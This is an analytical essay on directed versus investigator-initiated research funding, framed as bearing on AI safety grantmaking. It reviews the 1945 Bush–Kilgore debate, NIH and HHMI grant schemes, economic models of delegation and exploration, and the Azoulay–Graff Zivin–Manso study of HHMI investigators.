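# Directed and investigator-initiated research funding: what the evidence shows and what it implies for AI safety

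## What it means to direct research, and how funding modes are compared

Research funding is directed when the funder sets the topic, problem or product before researchers apply. It is investigator-initiated when researchers propose the topic, even if the funder then approves a defined project. Most large funders use both. Economists have studied the choice mainly in American medicine because, as Sampat points out in *Taking Stock*, they can link the grant records of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to papers, patents and drugs. The few philanthropies that fund AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, face the same choice.

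### The dispute of 1945

During the Second World War the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid civilian scientists to work on military problems. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted federal support to continue in peacetime and introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945 aimed at creating a National Science Foundation (NSF). Kevles writes in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* that Kilgore wanted the government to plan research around social purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside.

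Bush also wanted the money to continue, but not on those terms. He sent Kilgore a 12-page letter opposing the 1943 bill. His chief complaint, according to Physics Today's *NSF and postwar US science*, was that Kilgore had conceived the benefits of science too narrowly. Bush then manoeuvred to have President Roosevelt ask him for a report, as Mazuzan (1994) recounts in *The National Science Foundation*, and delivered *Science, the Endless Frontier* in July 1945. Its central claim is that scientific progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice" (reprinted in NSF, 2023). Bush argued that nobody can forecast the result of a particular investigation, and that many important discoveries came out of experiments with quite different purposes. He therefore expected advances against heart disease and cancer to come from subjects unrelated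 to either.

Bush would leave discovery to investigators, but he thought government initiative could be very effective in development. In the same report, he credited government coordination with getting penicillin from the laboratory to the troops in a fraction of the usual time.

Kilgore did not advocate giving scientists orders in the laboratory. His subcommittee's report of February 1946, printed in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946), lists among its principles freedom for the individual scientist and "minimum central control", and it leaves the choice of projects to the agency's scientific staff. By then the two camps disagreed mostly about who would control the agency and how its money would be distributed. Kilgore's bill put a presidential appointee in charge and reserved at least a quarter of the funds for geographic distribution among the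 states. Bush wanted a part-time board of scientists to appoint the director, and he wanted the money to go to the best investigators wherever they were. Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it because the agency would be "divorced from control by the people". The Act that created the NSF in 1950 gave the president the power to appoint both the director and the board.

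While Congress argued, NIH took over the leftover wartime medical contracts and converted them into grants. *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, by the former NIH programme officer Ginexi, explains that a contract gives the government control over the direction and goals of the work, whereas a grant leaves the scientist to identify the problem. NIH chose Cassius Van Slyke, a Public Health Service officer, to run the programme, and he advertised the grants to readers of *Science* in *New Horizons in Medical Research* (1946). He promised that a grant did not imply "any degree of Federal control, supervision, or direction of the research project" (quoted in Sampat). Wartime scientists, he argued, had passed up promising bypaths to reach their objectives quickly, but in ordinary science the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings than the main road.

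The programme grew larger than either Bush or Van Slyke seems to have foreseen, as NIH's budget rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Congress began to ask what it was getting for the money. Lawrence Fountain, a congressman from North Carolina, complained in the early 1960s that NIH let investigators change an approved project however they liked. He argued that if the agency meant to fund projects rather than people, it ought to approve the changes. NIH responded to a budget cut in 1964 with new regulations and paperwork for grantees.

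### Five decisions inside a funding scheme

A funding scheme settles at least five things: who picks the topic, whether the funder chooses a person or a project, how long the money lasts, how the funder checks progress, and who makes the award. Arguments about "directed" research tend to conflate them. Whether a scientist may abandon an approved project, for example, is a separate question from who chose the topic. Four schemes recur throughout the literature, and each combines these features differently.

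The R01 is NIH's most common grant for independent research. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* defines it as support for "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project" by a named investigator, normally for one to five years, after which the investigator can compete for renewal. Most applicants answer a parent announcement, a standing notice that names no area of scientific interest. Panels of outside scientists score the applications, an advisory council considers how they fit the mission of the NIH institute that would fund them, and the institute's director decides which to fund.

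A request for applications (RFA) is NIH's version of a targeted call, a published invitation to apply for money set aside for a named topic. NIH's *2.3.5 Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)* says that an RFA covers a well-defined scientific area, serves specific programme objectives, and states how much money is available and roughly how many awards NIH expects to make. Applicants still devise their own projects, but because they must stay within the area, NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, tells them that NIH does not count their applications as investigator-initiated. Direction is a matter of degree, and the ordinary programme announcement falls between the RFA and the parent announcement. An institute uses it to signal interest in an area, and NIH generally treats the resulting applications as investigator-initiated.

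The labels also overlap, because an R01 is a type of grant that NIH awards both through RFAs and through open announcements. Here, an "ordinary" R01 means one that a researcher wins through an open announcement.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy, hires scientists and lets them stay in their university laboratories. HHMI calls the approach "people, not projects". An investigator's appointment lasts seven years and is renewable. The term was five years until 2018, when HHMI lengthened it for a new cohort of 19 investigators, according to Inside Philanthropy's article *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*.

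General support is money that a funder gives to an organisation or person without tying it to a particular project. *How a Massive Science Funder Gives Biomedical Researchers Leeway to Work* uses this name for HHMI's funding, which is about $9 million per investigator over a term. Philanthropies also give general support to whole organisations, and then whoever runs the organisation decides how to use it. A junior researcher there may have no more say over research topics than an employee anywhere else.

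| Decision | Ordinary R01 | NIH request for applications | Howard Hughes appointment | Philanthropic general support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic | The researcher, within an institute's mission | NIH picks the area, the researcher picks the project | The researcher | The grantee, within a mission the funder chose to back |
| Person or project | Project | Project | Person | Organisation or person |
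| How long the money lasts | One to five years, then competition for renewal | Depends on the call | Seven years, renewable | Varies by funder |
| How the funder checks progress | Yearly budget periods and review at renewal | Much the same, with closer NIH involvement in cooperative agreements | Scientific review at the end of the term | Varies, often a general report and a decision on renewal |
| Who makes the award | Institute director, after outside scoring and an advisory council | The institute, usually after scoring by a special panel | HHMI | The funder's staff or board |

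The top row matters most for interpreting the evidence. The best-known study in this literature, by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared Howard Hughes investigators with similar NIH grantees and found that the Howard Hughes investigators produced more highly cited papers and more flops. Scientists in both groups had picked their own topics, because the NIH's R01 grant is also investigator-initiated. The groups differed in most of the other rows, and Sampat adds that HHMI also gives detailed feedback and demands less paperwork. The study therefore tests the combined effect of these differences, not whether a funder should specify the topic.

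RFA grants and ordinary R01s are more comparable, since they come from the same agency and can be the same type of grant. But they differ in more than topic. An RFA usually has its own review panel, and its applicants compete against one another for reserved money. NIAID staff fund RFA applications mostly in order of score but may skip some to meet a programme need.

A funder can also give up some control over one decision while taking more control over another, as NIH has done since 2025. Ginexi, who opposes the changes, counts 83% fewer funding notices in 2025 than in recent years and describes a push to move applicants onto parent announcements. On paper, that makes NIH funding more investigator-initiated. But over the same period, according to Ginexi, the government began requiring political approval before NIH can publish a targeted call, and required awards to match the administration's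 priorities. A funder may even direct research after making the award. NIH reports that since the 2025 fiscal year some grants have changed scope, which can mean new aims or objectives, to align them with agency priorities.

### What the studies count

Researchers who compare funding schemes count what they can trace, and most of them use some mixture of citations, patents and measures of novelty.

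A citation percentile ranks a paper by how often later papers cite it, compared with other papers from the same field and year. A paper at the 99th percentile has more citations than 99% of those papers. This makes it fairer to compare an immunologist with a botanist, and it lets researchers look at the extremes as well as the average, which matters if a funding scheme produces both more hits and more failures. The percentile measures attention from other scientists but not practical use, and it takes years to settle. In a very small or new field, there may be few people to cite a paper and no obvious set of peers to rank it against.

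Patents are a measure closer to practical use. Sampat reports that only 8% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, while 31% lead to an article that a private-sector patent cites, so counting only the direct patents would miss most of the connection. Counting the cited articles assumes that a citation reflects a real intellectual debt, which Sampat thinks still needs checking. Medicines are also harder to trace, because the US drug regulator's register linking patents to products covers mainly small-molecule drugs and leaves out biologics, a growing share of new treatments. Better surgery or a useful negative result may never appear in a patent.

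Researchers measure novelty by the vocabulary of papers, for instance by how recently a paper's medical terms entered the literature. Using such a measure in 2020, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found that NIH-funded papers were less likely than others to build on recent ideas. However, a paper can use new terms without containing a good idea, or present an original idea in old terms. The measure also covers only published papers, so it cannot show whether reviewers turned down newer ideas or nobody proposed them. Novelty is also different from risk. In a study of NIH renewals that Sampat describes, riskier work hurt an investigator's chances, while novelty, defined as new combinations of ideas, was associated with better chances.

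None of these measures shows whether the research achieved the funder's purpose. If an institute issues an RFA on a neglected disease, the citation percentiles of the resulting papers show how other scientists received them, but not whether a treatment is any closer. This biases comparisons against directed funding whenever its benefits lie outside the literature.

### Separating the scheme from the people in it

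A selection effect is a difference in results that comes from who was funded rather than how. HHMI looks for exceptional biologists, who would probably do well on R01s too. Selection could make RFAs look better or worse, since applicants may be experts already working on the topic or people who had trouble getting money elsewhere. The applicant pools also overlap, as NIAID tells applicants who fail under an RFA that they can resubmit the same project as an investigator-initiated application.

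Random assignment would remove the problem, but funders seldom allow it. Economists mostly rely on four substitutes.

In matching studies, researchers pair each scientist in one funding scheme with a scientist in another who had a similar field, career stage and publication record beforehand, then compare their later work. The researchers cannot match scientists on factors missing from the records, such as ambition or an unpublished idea that impressed the selectors.

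In a **difference-in-differences** study, researchers take the change in a funded group's output after the award and subtract the change in a comparison group's output over the same years. This removes any constant gap between the groups, but the result is misleading if the funded scientists' output was already growing faster, as it may well have been if the funder was looking for rising talent.

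In a **regression discontinuity** design, researchers compare applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with those who scored just below it, reasoning that little except luck separates the two groups. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used a version of this design to study NIH postdoctoral fellowships and found effects on publications and on staying active in research. Such a result holds only for applicants near the cut-off.

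**Instrumental variables** are factors that affect the outcome only by changing funding. Researchers use only the variation in funding that these factors cause. In one study of NIH, Azoulay and colleagues used funding windfalls that the agency's two-stage review gave to some research areas. This approach fails if the windfalls were related to how promising the science was.

Regression discontinuity is usually the most convincing of the four methods, but it is poorly suited to directed funding. It needs a sharp score cut-off between funded and unfunded applications. Under an RFA, NIAID sets no fixed cut-off in advance and lets staff depart from the ranking to meet programme needs. The method also needs the scores of unsuccessful applicants, which, according to Sampat, NIH has so far made available only to select researchers.

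## What researchers know and what funders can coordinate

Much of the theory about who should pick research topics depends on what researchers and funders each know. Researchers usually have what economists call private information: they know more than a funder about the prospects of their own line of work, including hunches they cannot yet defend on paper. A funder can often see more of the field at once, and can coordinate it by moving people from crowded problems to neglected ones. The case for letting researchers choose is stronger the more their private information matters, and the case for directing them is stronger the more they get in one another's way.

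### The jigsaw and the laboratory

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers in separate rooms would be useless, since few of any one person's pieces would fit together. The helpers do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists follow one another's progress in this way through published results. Nobody knows the finished picture, so the work can only go step by step, and Polanyi argues that it goes best if the most competent person decides each step. Under a single authority, he argues, the whole group would do no better than the person in charge.

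Polanyi, a former professor of physical chemistry, wanted grants to follow scientific opinion rather than simply go to whoever asked, so that money would move from exhausted subjects to promising ones. But he rejected steering science towards public welfare. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. As evidence, he recalled that when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 about the technical uses of relativity, neither could think of any. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story supports his claim about Einstein, who could not have foreseen the bomb, but a highly directed programme produced the bomb. Polanyi accepts that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency.

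His other main evidence is a failed attempt at coordination. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed government money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, which they seem to have ignored. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. One survey by committees that had no money to offer is weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially as he had opposed the exercise from the start.

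Polanyi's jigsaw analogy also depends on conditions that real research may not meet. The helpers can all see the board, they all want the same picture, and each watches a particular section, so they seldom reach for the same piece. The argument is weaker if results stay unpublished or researchers all crowd into one area. Polanyi also measures success by the advance of science as scientists judge it, whereas a funder may want a cure or a safer machine. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks Polanyi's main conclusions should be more moderate.

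The economist Richard Nelson made a narrower version of the argument. In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) studied how Bell Telephone Laboratories came to invent the transistor. He concluded that a laboratory should give its scientists wide freedom if their aims coincide with the laboratory's and they know more about their options than a central authority does. He argued that scientists at the frontier often have a feel for what is promising but cannot put it into words, so a research director is likely to judge less well even after asking them. The second condition usually fails when many people's choices depend heavily on one another, because each decision should then take account of what everyone else is doing, and only the central authority knows that. Nelson thought basic research mostly avoided this problem, since few people need to coordinate at any one time and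 they tend to know each other's work.

Even so, Bell's managers steered research a good deal. They employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, and they hired more physicists as semiconductor research grew more promising. If a scientist moved into a new area that proved of no interest to the laboratory, the managers would eventually ask him or her to return to relevant work or resign. Bell chose the fields through hiring and let scientists choose their projects. This is only one case, picked because the research succeeded, but it shows that a funder can coordinate at one level while relying on researchers' private information at another.

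### Control and initiative

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model what a principal gains and loses by delegating a decision to an agent. They had firms mainly in mind, but the model also fits a funder and a researcher. Both can put effort into finding out which of several projects is worth doing. The funder succeeds with probability *E* and the researcher with probability *e*. The funder's favourite project is worth *B* to the funder, and the researcher's favourite is worth *αB* to the funder on average. Here *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the researcher's aims match the funder's.

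Suppose that the funder keeps the right to decide. An informed funder picks its own favourite, and an uninformed one approves whatever an informed researcher proposes. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the funder expects

*EB + (1 − E)eαB*.

If the funder delegates, the researcher's favourite goes ahead whenever the researcher is informed, and the funder's only when the researcher has found nothing. The funder then expects

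*eαB + (1 − e)EB*.

For the same *E* and *e*, control is worth more, by *Ee(1 − α)B*, because the right to decide matters only when both sides are informed and want different things. But *e* does not stay the same. Researchers who expect the funder to overrule them have less reason to investigate, so delegation raises *e*. Take *B* = 1, *E* = 0.3 and *α* = 0.8. With control and *e* = 0.5, the funder expects 0.58. Delegation with the same effort gives 0.55, but if freedom raises *e* to 0.7, it gives 0.65. (This holds *E* fixed. In the full model the funder also investigates less once it has delegated.)

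The argument for delegation fails when *E* is at least as large as *α*. A funder that well informed gains nothing from the researcher's extra initiative, because an uninformed researcher would let the funder's better idea go ahead. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep the decisions they know most about, and those where they cannot trust the agent's preferences. In the basic version of their model, they assume that the agent does not respond to pay. Gustavo Manso models separately how to pay people so that they will experiment.

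Their distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision) matters for grantmaking too. A principal with too many decisions to study ends up approving what the agent suggests. By the same logic, a small foundation that publishes a tightly worded call but has no time to assess the projects has less control over the research than it appears to.

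Giving researchers freedom may be worthwhile even if they know nothing the funder doesn't. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) assume only that scientists like choosing their own work and accept lower wages for it. In their model, a product worth *V* requires a series of successful stages. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative that does not advance the product. A scientist who is free to choose takes the practical approach with probability *a*. A scientist made to follow the less appealing approach suffers a cost *z*, so a firm that insists on the practical one has to pay higher wages to compensate for that risk.

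At the final stage, with one scientist at work and a basic wage *R*, freedom yields *apV − R* and direction yields *pV − R − (1 − a)z*. Direction is better when *pV* is greater than *z*. At earlier stages, the value of reaching the next stage replaces *V*, and this value is smaller the earlier the stage. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-stage drug worth $10 billion. With one stage left, scientists' wages hardly matter compared with keeping everyone on the task. But if the chance of completing the last nine stages is one in a thousand, completing the first is worth only about $10 million, and it may be better to employ cheaper scientists and accept that some will work on other things.

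They also work through an eight-stage case in which teams can vary in size. The best plan leaves scientists free for three stages and then directs them for five, which gives a 7.8% chance of reaching the product. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the firm has to pay a higher wage and so hires too few scientists in the early stages. The example is tilted in favour of freedom, though, because it assumes that free scientists cost nothing and that a university can employ any number of them. The evidence that a wage gap exists comes from Scott Stern's comparison of job offers to new biology PhDs, which Aghion and colleagues summarise as a difference of roughly 20–30% of salary.

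In an extension of the theory, the alternative approach sometimes opens up new lines of research. This makes it worth leaving scientists free for longer, because a firm would ignore new lines that are too far from a product. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later applied the theory to mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, predicting that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. This prediction is about who does which kind of work, not whether free researchers do it better.

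For a grantmaker, the model's main weakness is that it compares universities with firms. Researchers who win a targeted grant still choose their own methods, and those who apply may have wanted to work on the topic anyway. For such researchers *z* is close to zero, and in the basic model the case for freedom disappears. That case is strongest when the work is far from any payoff and the funder would have to draw researchers away from work they much prefer.

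### Paying for research and choosing its subject

The economic case for public and charitable funding started from a different problem, which is that companies do too little research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information and gives three reasons for the shortfall. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure without weakening the incentive to succeed. Its results are hard to keep to oneself. Others can also use those results at almost no extra cost, so charging for them wastes some of their value. Suppose tests show that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who relied on that property would owe the discoverer something, including a rival who went on to test related metals, but no patent law could keep track of it all. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic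 research, whose results are mainly used in other research.

Nelson had made a related argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and restated it in the transistor study. The results of basic research are so unpredictable that a company with a narrow range of products cannot be confident of using them. A company with a broad range can be more confident, which helps explain why a firm like Bell paid for basic research.

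Both arguments show that somebody other than a profit-seeking firm should pay, but not that the payer should choose the topic. Choosing the topic makes sense only if the shortfall is worse in some topics than in others and the funder knows which. Arrow was wary on this point, citing the economist Charles Hitch's view that governments avoid risky inventions and centralise too much, and he suggested a wider variety of contracts with individuals.

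Arrow did see one weakness in a decentralised system, which is that competing firms do not share their results freely enough. At the start of an inquiry nobody can say with much confidence which line is best, so it is important to pursue a wide variety and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Each decision to continue or stop should draw on everything learned so far in all the projects. This is an argument for open exchange and for somebody who looks across projects, but it does not require a funder to pick the winner at the outset.

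In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) argued that his and Arrow's early papers had explained universities and public laboratories too much as responses to market failure. He said the papers also treated uncertainty as if people could assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, when often nobody had imagined the path the research would take. If so, a funder may badly misjudge an option because it is not on the funder's list.

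### Crowding and neglect

Researchers with good judgment can still divide themselves badly among methods. Suppose that two methods might solve a problem and one is clearly more promising. If everyone picks it, the last few people to join add very little and might have done more good on the weaker method. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) and noted that ambition can help solve it. A scientist who cares only about truth may join the others on the stronger method, while one who wants recognition may choose the weaker method because fewer people will share the credit.

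Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets essentially all the credit. Strevens argued that this suits discoveries that add little for society when made a second time, because it draws effort towards the programme most likely to succeed. Both models assume that scientists have a fair idea of each programme's chances and respond to them. The priority rule works less well where a second result has real value, as when a replication exposes an error, because the reward for coming second is too small.

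Competition for credit or profit can also draw too many people to the same problems. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani show that competing innovators put too much effort into the most rewarding problems and take them up too soon, because each entrant considers their own chance of winning but not how much they reduce everyone else's. *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, describes how firms race towards easy projects and neglect projects whose benefits would mostly go to others. Both problems shrink if innovators receive roughly what they add to total value, or if a newcomer does not reduce anyone else's chances.

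Bryan and Lemus also show how much a funder would need to know to correct the direction of research. The right policy depends on the value and difficulty of inventions that nobody is pursuing. A funder cannot observe either, although it can fairly easily see when many researchers are working on the same problem.

Researchers may also neglect work because it mainly benefits later researchers. In *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider assume that all questions are connected, so the chance of answering one depends on how novel it is and on what people already know. A question far from existing knowledge is harder to answer, but the answer can open a new area for later researchers. The researcher choosing the question doesn't count all of that benefit, so a funder may do well to reward work on more novel questions than the researcher would have chosen. The argument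 fails if the questions are so novel that researchers rarely answer them, or if nobody follows up on the answers.

### Two researchers and three approaches

A small example lets us compare the value of private information with the value of coordination. Two researchers are trying to solve a problem. Approach A works with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.4, independently of each other. Two people on the same approach have no better chance than one. A researcher who succeeds alone gets one unit of credit, and if both succeed, they split it.

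If both researchers choose A, each has an expected credit of 0.30 (half of 0.6). A researcher who moved to B would get full credit if B worked and A failed (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), and half if both worked (half of 0.24 = 0.12). The total is 0.28, less than 0.30, so neither moves, and the chance of solving the problem is 0.60. A funder who assigns one researcher to each approach raises that chance to 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. The funder needs no special insight, because everybody knows the odds. The researchers duplicate each other's work only because of how they share the credit.

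The margin is narrow. If B's chance were 0.45, a researcher who moved there would expect 0.315, and the two researchers would separate without any help. Adding a third researcher would have the same effect, because three people on A would expect only 0.20 each and one of them would do better on B. In both cases, the researchers' own ambition would divide them between A and B, as Kitcher argued it could.

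Now suppose one of the researchers knows of an approach C, also independent of the others, which works with probability 0.8 but which the funder would rate at 0.2. If the researchers choose freely, this one takes C, the other stays on A, and the chance of success is 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92. If the funder assigns the approaches, it still picks A and B, which seem to be the best pair, and the chance is still 0.76. If the funder cannot tell in advance whether such a researcher exists, free choice gives a higher chance of success only when the probability that one exists is above one half.

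A third policy avoids much of the trade-off. Suppose the funder lets both researchers choose but adds a bonus of 0.05 units of credit for work on B. When neither researcher knows of C, B is now worth 0.33, against 0.30 for joining the other researcher on A, so one works on A and the other on B. When one of them knows of C, that researcher still prefers it, and the other does best on A.

| Policy | Nobody knows of C | One researcher knows of C |
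|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.60 (both on A) | 0.92 (A and C) |
| Funder assigns the approaches | 0.76 (A and B) | 0.76 (A and B) |
| Free choice with a small bonus for B | 0.76 (A and B) | 0.92 (A and C) |

The bonus works this well only if each researcher can see what the other is doing, as in Polanyi's jigsaw. It also has to be between 0.02 and 0.12. Below that range nobody moves to B, and above it the bonus draws the second researcher away from A after the first has left for C, which lowers the chance of success to 0.88.

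The funder may not find out about C because, as Nelson argues, the researcher may be unable to explain why it is promising. Aghion and Tirole add that the researcher may not want to. In their model, an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's withholds information, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule the agent. A funder that leaves the final choice to the researcher may therefore hear more about the options.

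### What would have to be measured

The outcome in the example depends on three quantities, and a funder would need estimates of all three to know which case applied.

Researchers can be confident in an approach that is unlikely to work, so the quality of their private information matters. With the other researcher on A, a private approach beats B only if its true chance of success is above 0.4. A funder could test how good researchers' information is by asking them and its own staff to forecast the results of the same proposals before making any awards, then tracking what happens. The most informative proposals are those that the researchers rated highly and the staff did not. Funders rarely see how these turn out because they reject them. To find out, they would have to fund some of them anyway or trace those that went ahead with other money.

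To measure duplication, a funder needs to know how much the chance of success would fall if one group moved elsewhere. Counting the groups working on a topic is not enough, because ten laboratories studying one disease may be trying ten different approaches, and two that run the same experiment may catch each other's mistakes. In the example with both researchers on A, moving one of them to B would not lower the chance of success on A at all.

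The funder's accuracy matters mainly in close decisions, where an error can change which approaches it supports. It would choose A and C as long as it rated C's chance above 0.4, so even a rating of 0.45, far below the true 0.8, would lead to a 0.92 chance of success. A funder's record on established approaches may be a poor guide to how well it makes these close decisions, because it is most likely to misjudge unfamiliar ideas or never hear of them.

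If neither researchers nor funders can forecast well, spreading people out may still help. Suppose the researcher is wrong about C and its true chance of success is only 0.2. Putting one person on A and one on C then gives a 0.68 chance of success, which is worse than A and B but better than putting both on A.

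## Freedom to choose and change projects: Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Private information about an untested approach is of little use if the researcher who has it cannot risk failing. A scientist who needs an R01 grant renewed to keep a laboratory open may choose a project that is sure to yield papers, even though NIH lets scientists choose their topics. The study of HHMI investigators and NIH grantees tests a theory of this problem that Gustavo Manso, a coauthor, first developed for managers and employees.

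### How to pay for work that will probably fail

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, considers an agent who works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the agent can use a conventional method, try a new one, or shirk. Everyone knows that the conventional method succeeds with probability *p*, but nobody knows how good the new one is. At first its expected chance of success is *q*, which is lower than *p*. One success would raise that estimate to *s*, which is higher than *p*. To explore is to try the new method first, keep it if it works, and go back to the conventional method if it fails. Exploring yields at least as many successes as using the conventional method twice if

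*q ≥ p / (1 + s − p)*.

Suppose that the conventional method works half the time, and that a new one has a 35% chance of always working and otherwise never works. A researcher who tries the new method first can expect 0.35 successes in the first period and 0.675 in the second, because after a failure they can switch to the conventional method. The total of 1.025 is slightly more than the 1.0 expected from using the conventional method in both periods. But if the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period, the expected total is 0.70 for trying the new method and 0.75 for using the conventional one, so a researcher who wants as many successes as possible will choose the conventional method.

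In Manso's model, the funder cannot see which method the agent is using and can only pay according to results. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to explore pays nothing for a success in the first period, because such a payment would favour the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The funder also learns more by waiting, since a second success is more likely if the first came from the new method. The contract therefore pays for success in the second period, whether it follows a failure or another success. In the example, an agent who explores has a 35% chance of two successes in a row, compared with 25% for one who uses the conventional method, so paying for two in a row favours exploring.

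If the new method is unlikely enough to succeed, an early failure is better evidence that the agent tried it than two successes are, and the cheapest contract may pay the agent for failing early. Paying only for failure would reward people for doing nothing, so the funder must also reward lasting success. With or without the payment for failure, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

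Agents will wait for a late reward only if they trust the funder to pay it. A funder that cannot make promises beyond the current period can reward early success, which pushes the agent towards the conventional method, or reward early failure, which makes shirking attractive. Manso shows that if the new method requires enough extra effort from the agent, no series of short contracts will produce exploration. Conventional work does not require a long-term commitment from the funder. Exploration also depends on timely feedback, because the agent has to know whether the first attempt worked before deciding what to do next.

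Manso finds that job security does not always make exploration easier to induce, although his abstract calls it essential. The threat of dismissal discourages both shirking and exploring. It makes exploration harder to induce when the agent is mainly tempted to play safe, but can make it easier when the agent is mainly tempted to do nothing. A funder confident that its grantees will work hard anyway therefore has more reason to offer security than one that is unsure.

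Manso's model is about how someone tackles a problem, so it would apply equally if the funder had chosen the problem. Funders could tolerate or punish early failure in either a targeted call or an open grant. Manso also cites a different argument for tolerating failure, from the economist Bengt Holmström, who argued that pay should depend less on results in innovative work because they are a noisier measure of performance there. In a laboratory experiment that Manso ran with Florian Ederer, pay schemes that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation.

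### Seventy-three investigators

In the 1990s an HHMI appointment looked much like Manso's contract. Investigators thought the first review was fairly lax and that reviewers cared more about whether an investigator had taken on uncertain new projects than about what the investigator had achieved. The second review depended much more on performance. If HHMI dropped investigators, it gave them two more years of funding to wind down or find other support.

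In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The future HHMI investigators stood out even against these prizewinners, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from factors such as highly cited papers as an independent researcher, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They dropped scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 417 in total, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. Then they compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

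| Papers after appointment | HHMI investigators relative to weighted controls | Implied change in share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more | n/a |
| In the top 5% by citations | 55% more | about 12% higher |
| In the top 1% by citations | about 97% more | about 42% higher |
| Cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper | 35% more | about 3% lower |

Other measures also suggest that the investigators moved into new work. The keywords of their papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier papers, and a wider range of journals cited them. NIH reviewers gave their grant applications harsher scores, which would fit a move into work that panels found less convincing. The two groups' output diverged only after four to five years, about when a slow, risky project might start to produce results.

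The flops in the bottom row are weaker evidence of exploration than they first appear. Azoulay and colleagues emphasize them, arguing that if HHMI had merely picked brilliant people, its investigators would have had more hits but not more failures. However, the investigators published more papers of every kind. Dividing each estimate by the rise in total output gives a rough idea of how the mix changed. By that measure, flops made up about the same share of papers as before, while the share in the top 1% rose a great deal. A talented scientist with a larger laboratory might well produce that pattern without taking more risks. The change in keywords is better evidence of exploration because it concerns what the scientists studied.

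### Did HHMI find them or free them?

The essayist José Luis Ricón, on his site Nintil, accepts that HHMI investigators accomplished more than the controls but doubts that the appointment caused so much of the difference. Before the appointments, the investigators already averaged 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the controls. Over whole careers the ratio was 2.65, a much smaller change than the headline estimate. The career totals include papers from before the appointment, so they understate any later change. The most successful HHMI investigator had 144 top-1% papers and the most successful control had 38, although the control group was more than five times as large.

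The weighting also doesn't account for what HHMI's judges learn from interviewing candidates. According to Ricón, the statistical model that predicts who got an appointment explains only 16% of the variation. He compares the problem to choosing fund managers: of the 100 with the best returns over five years, some are skilled and others were lucky, and the lucky ones' returns will soon fall. The controls' output of top papers did fall after the appointment date. If HHMI's judges can tell skilled scientists from lucky ones in ways the published record doesn't show, a decline would be expected even if HHMI did nothing for its own investigators.

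Azoulay and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that the two groups were well matched beforehand on the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them. The early-career prizes also use a similar selection process, often with the same kinds of judges, so HHMI's panel is unlikely to be much better than the prize judges at spotting people who are about to branch out. Universities nominated the candidates, which made it harder for adventurous scientists to put themselves forward, but Ricón points out that a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate such people anyway. The delay before the groups diverged suggests that the judges weren't simply choosing people who they knew had good papers about to appear, but they may still have recognised people who would be exceptional a decade later.

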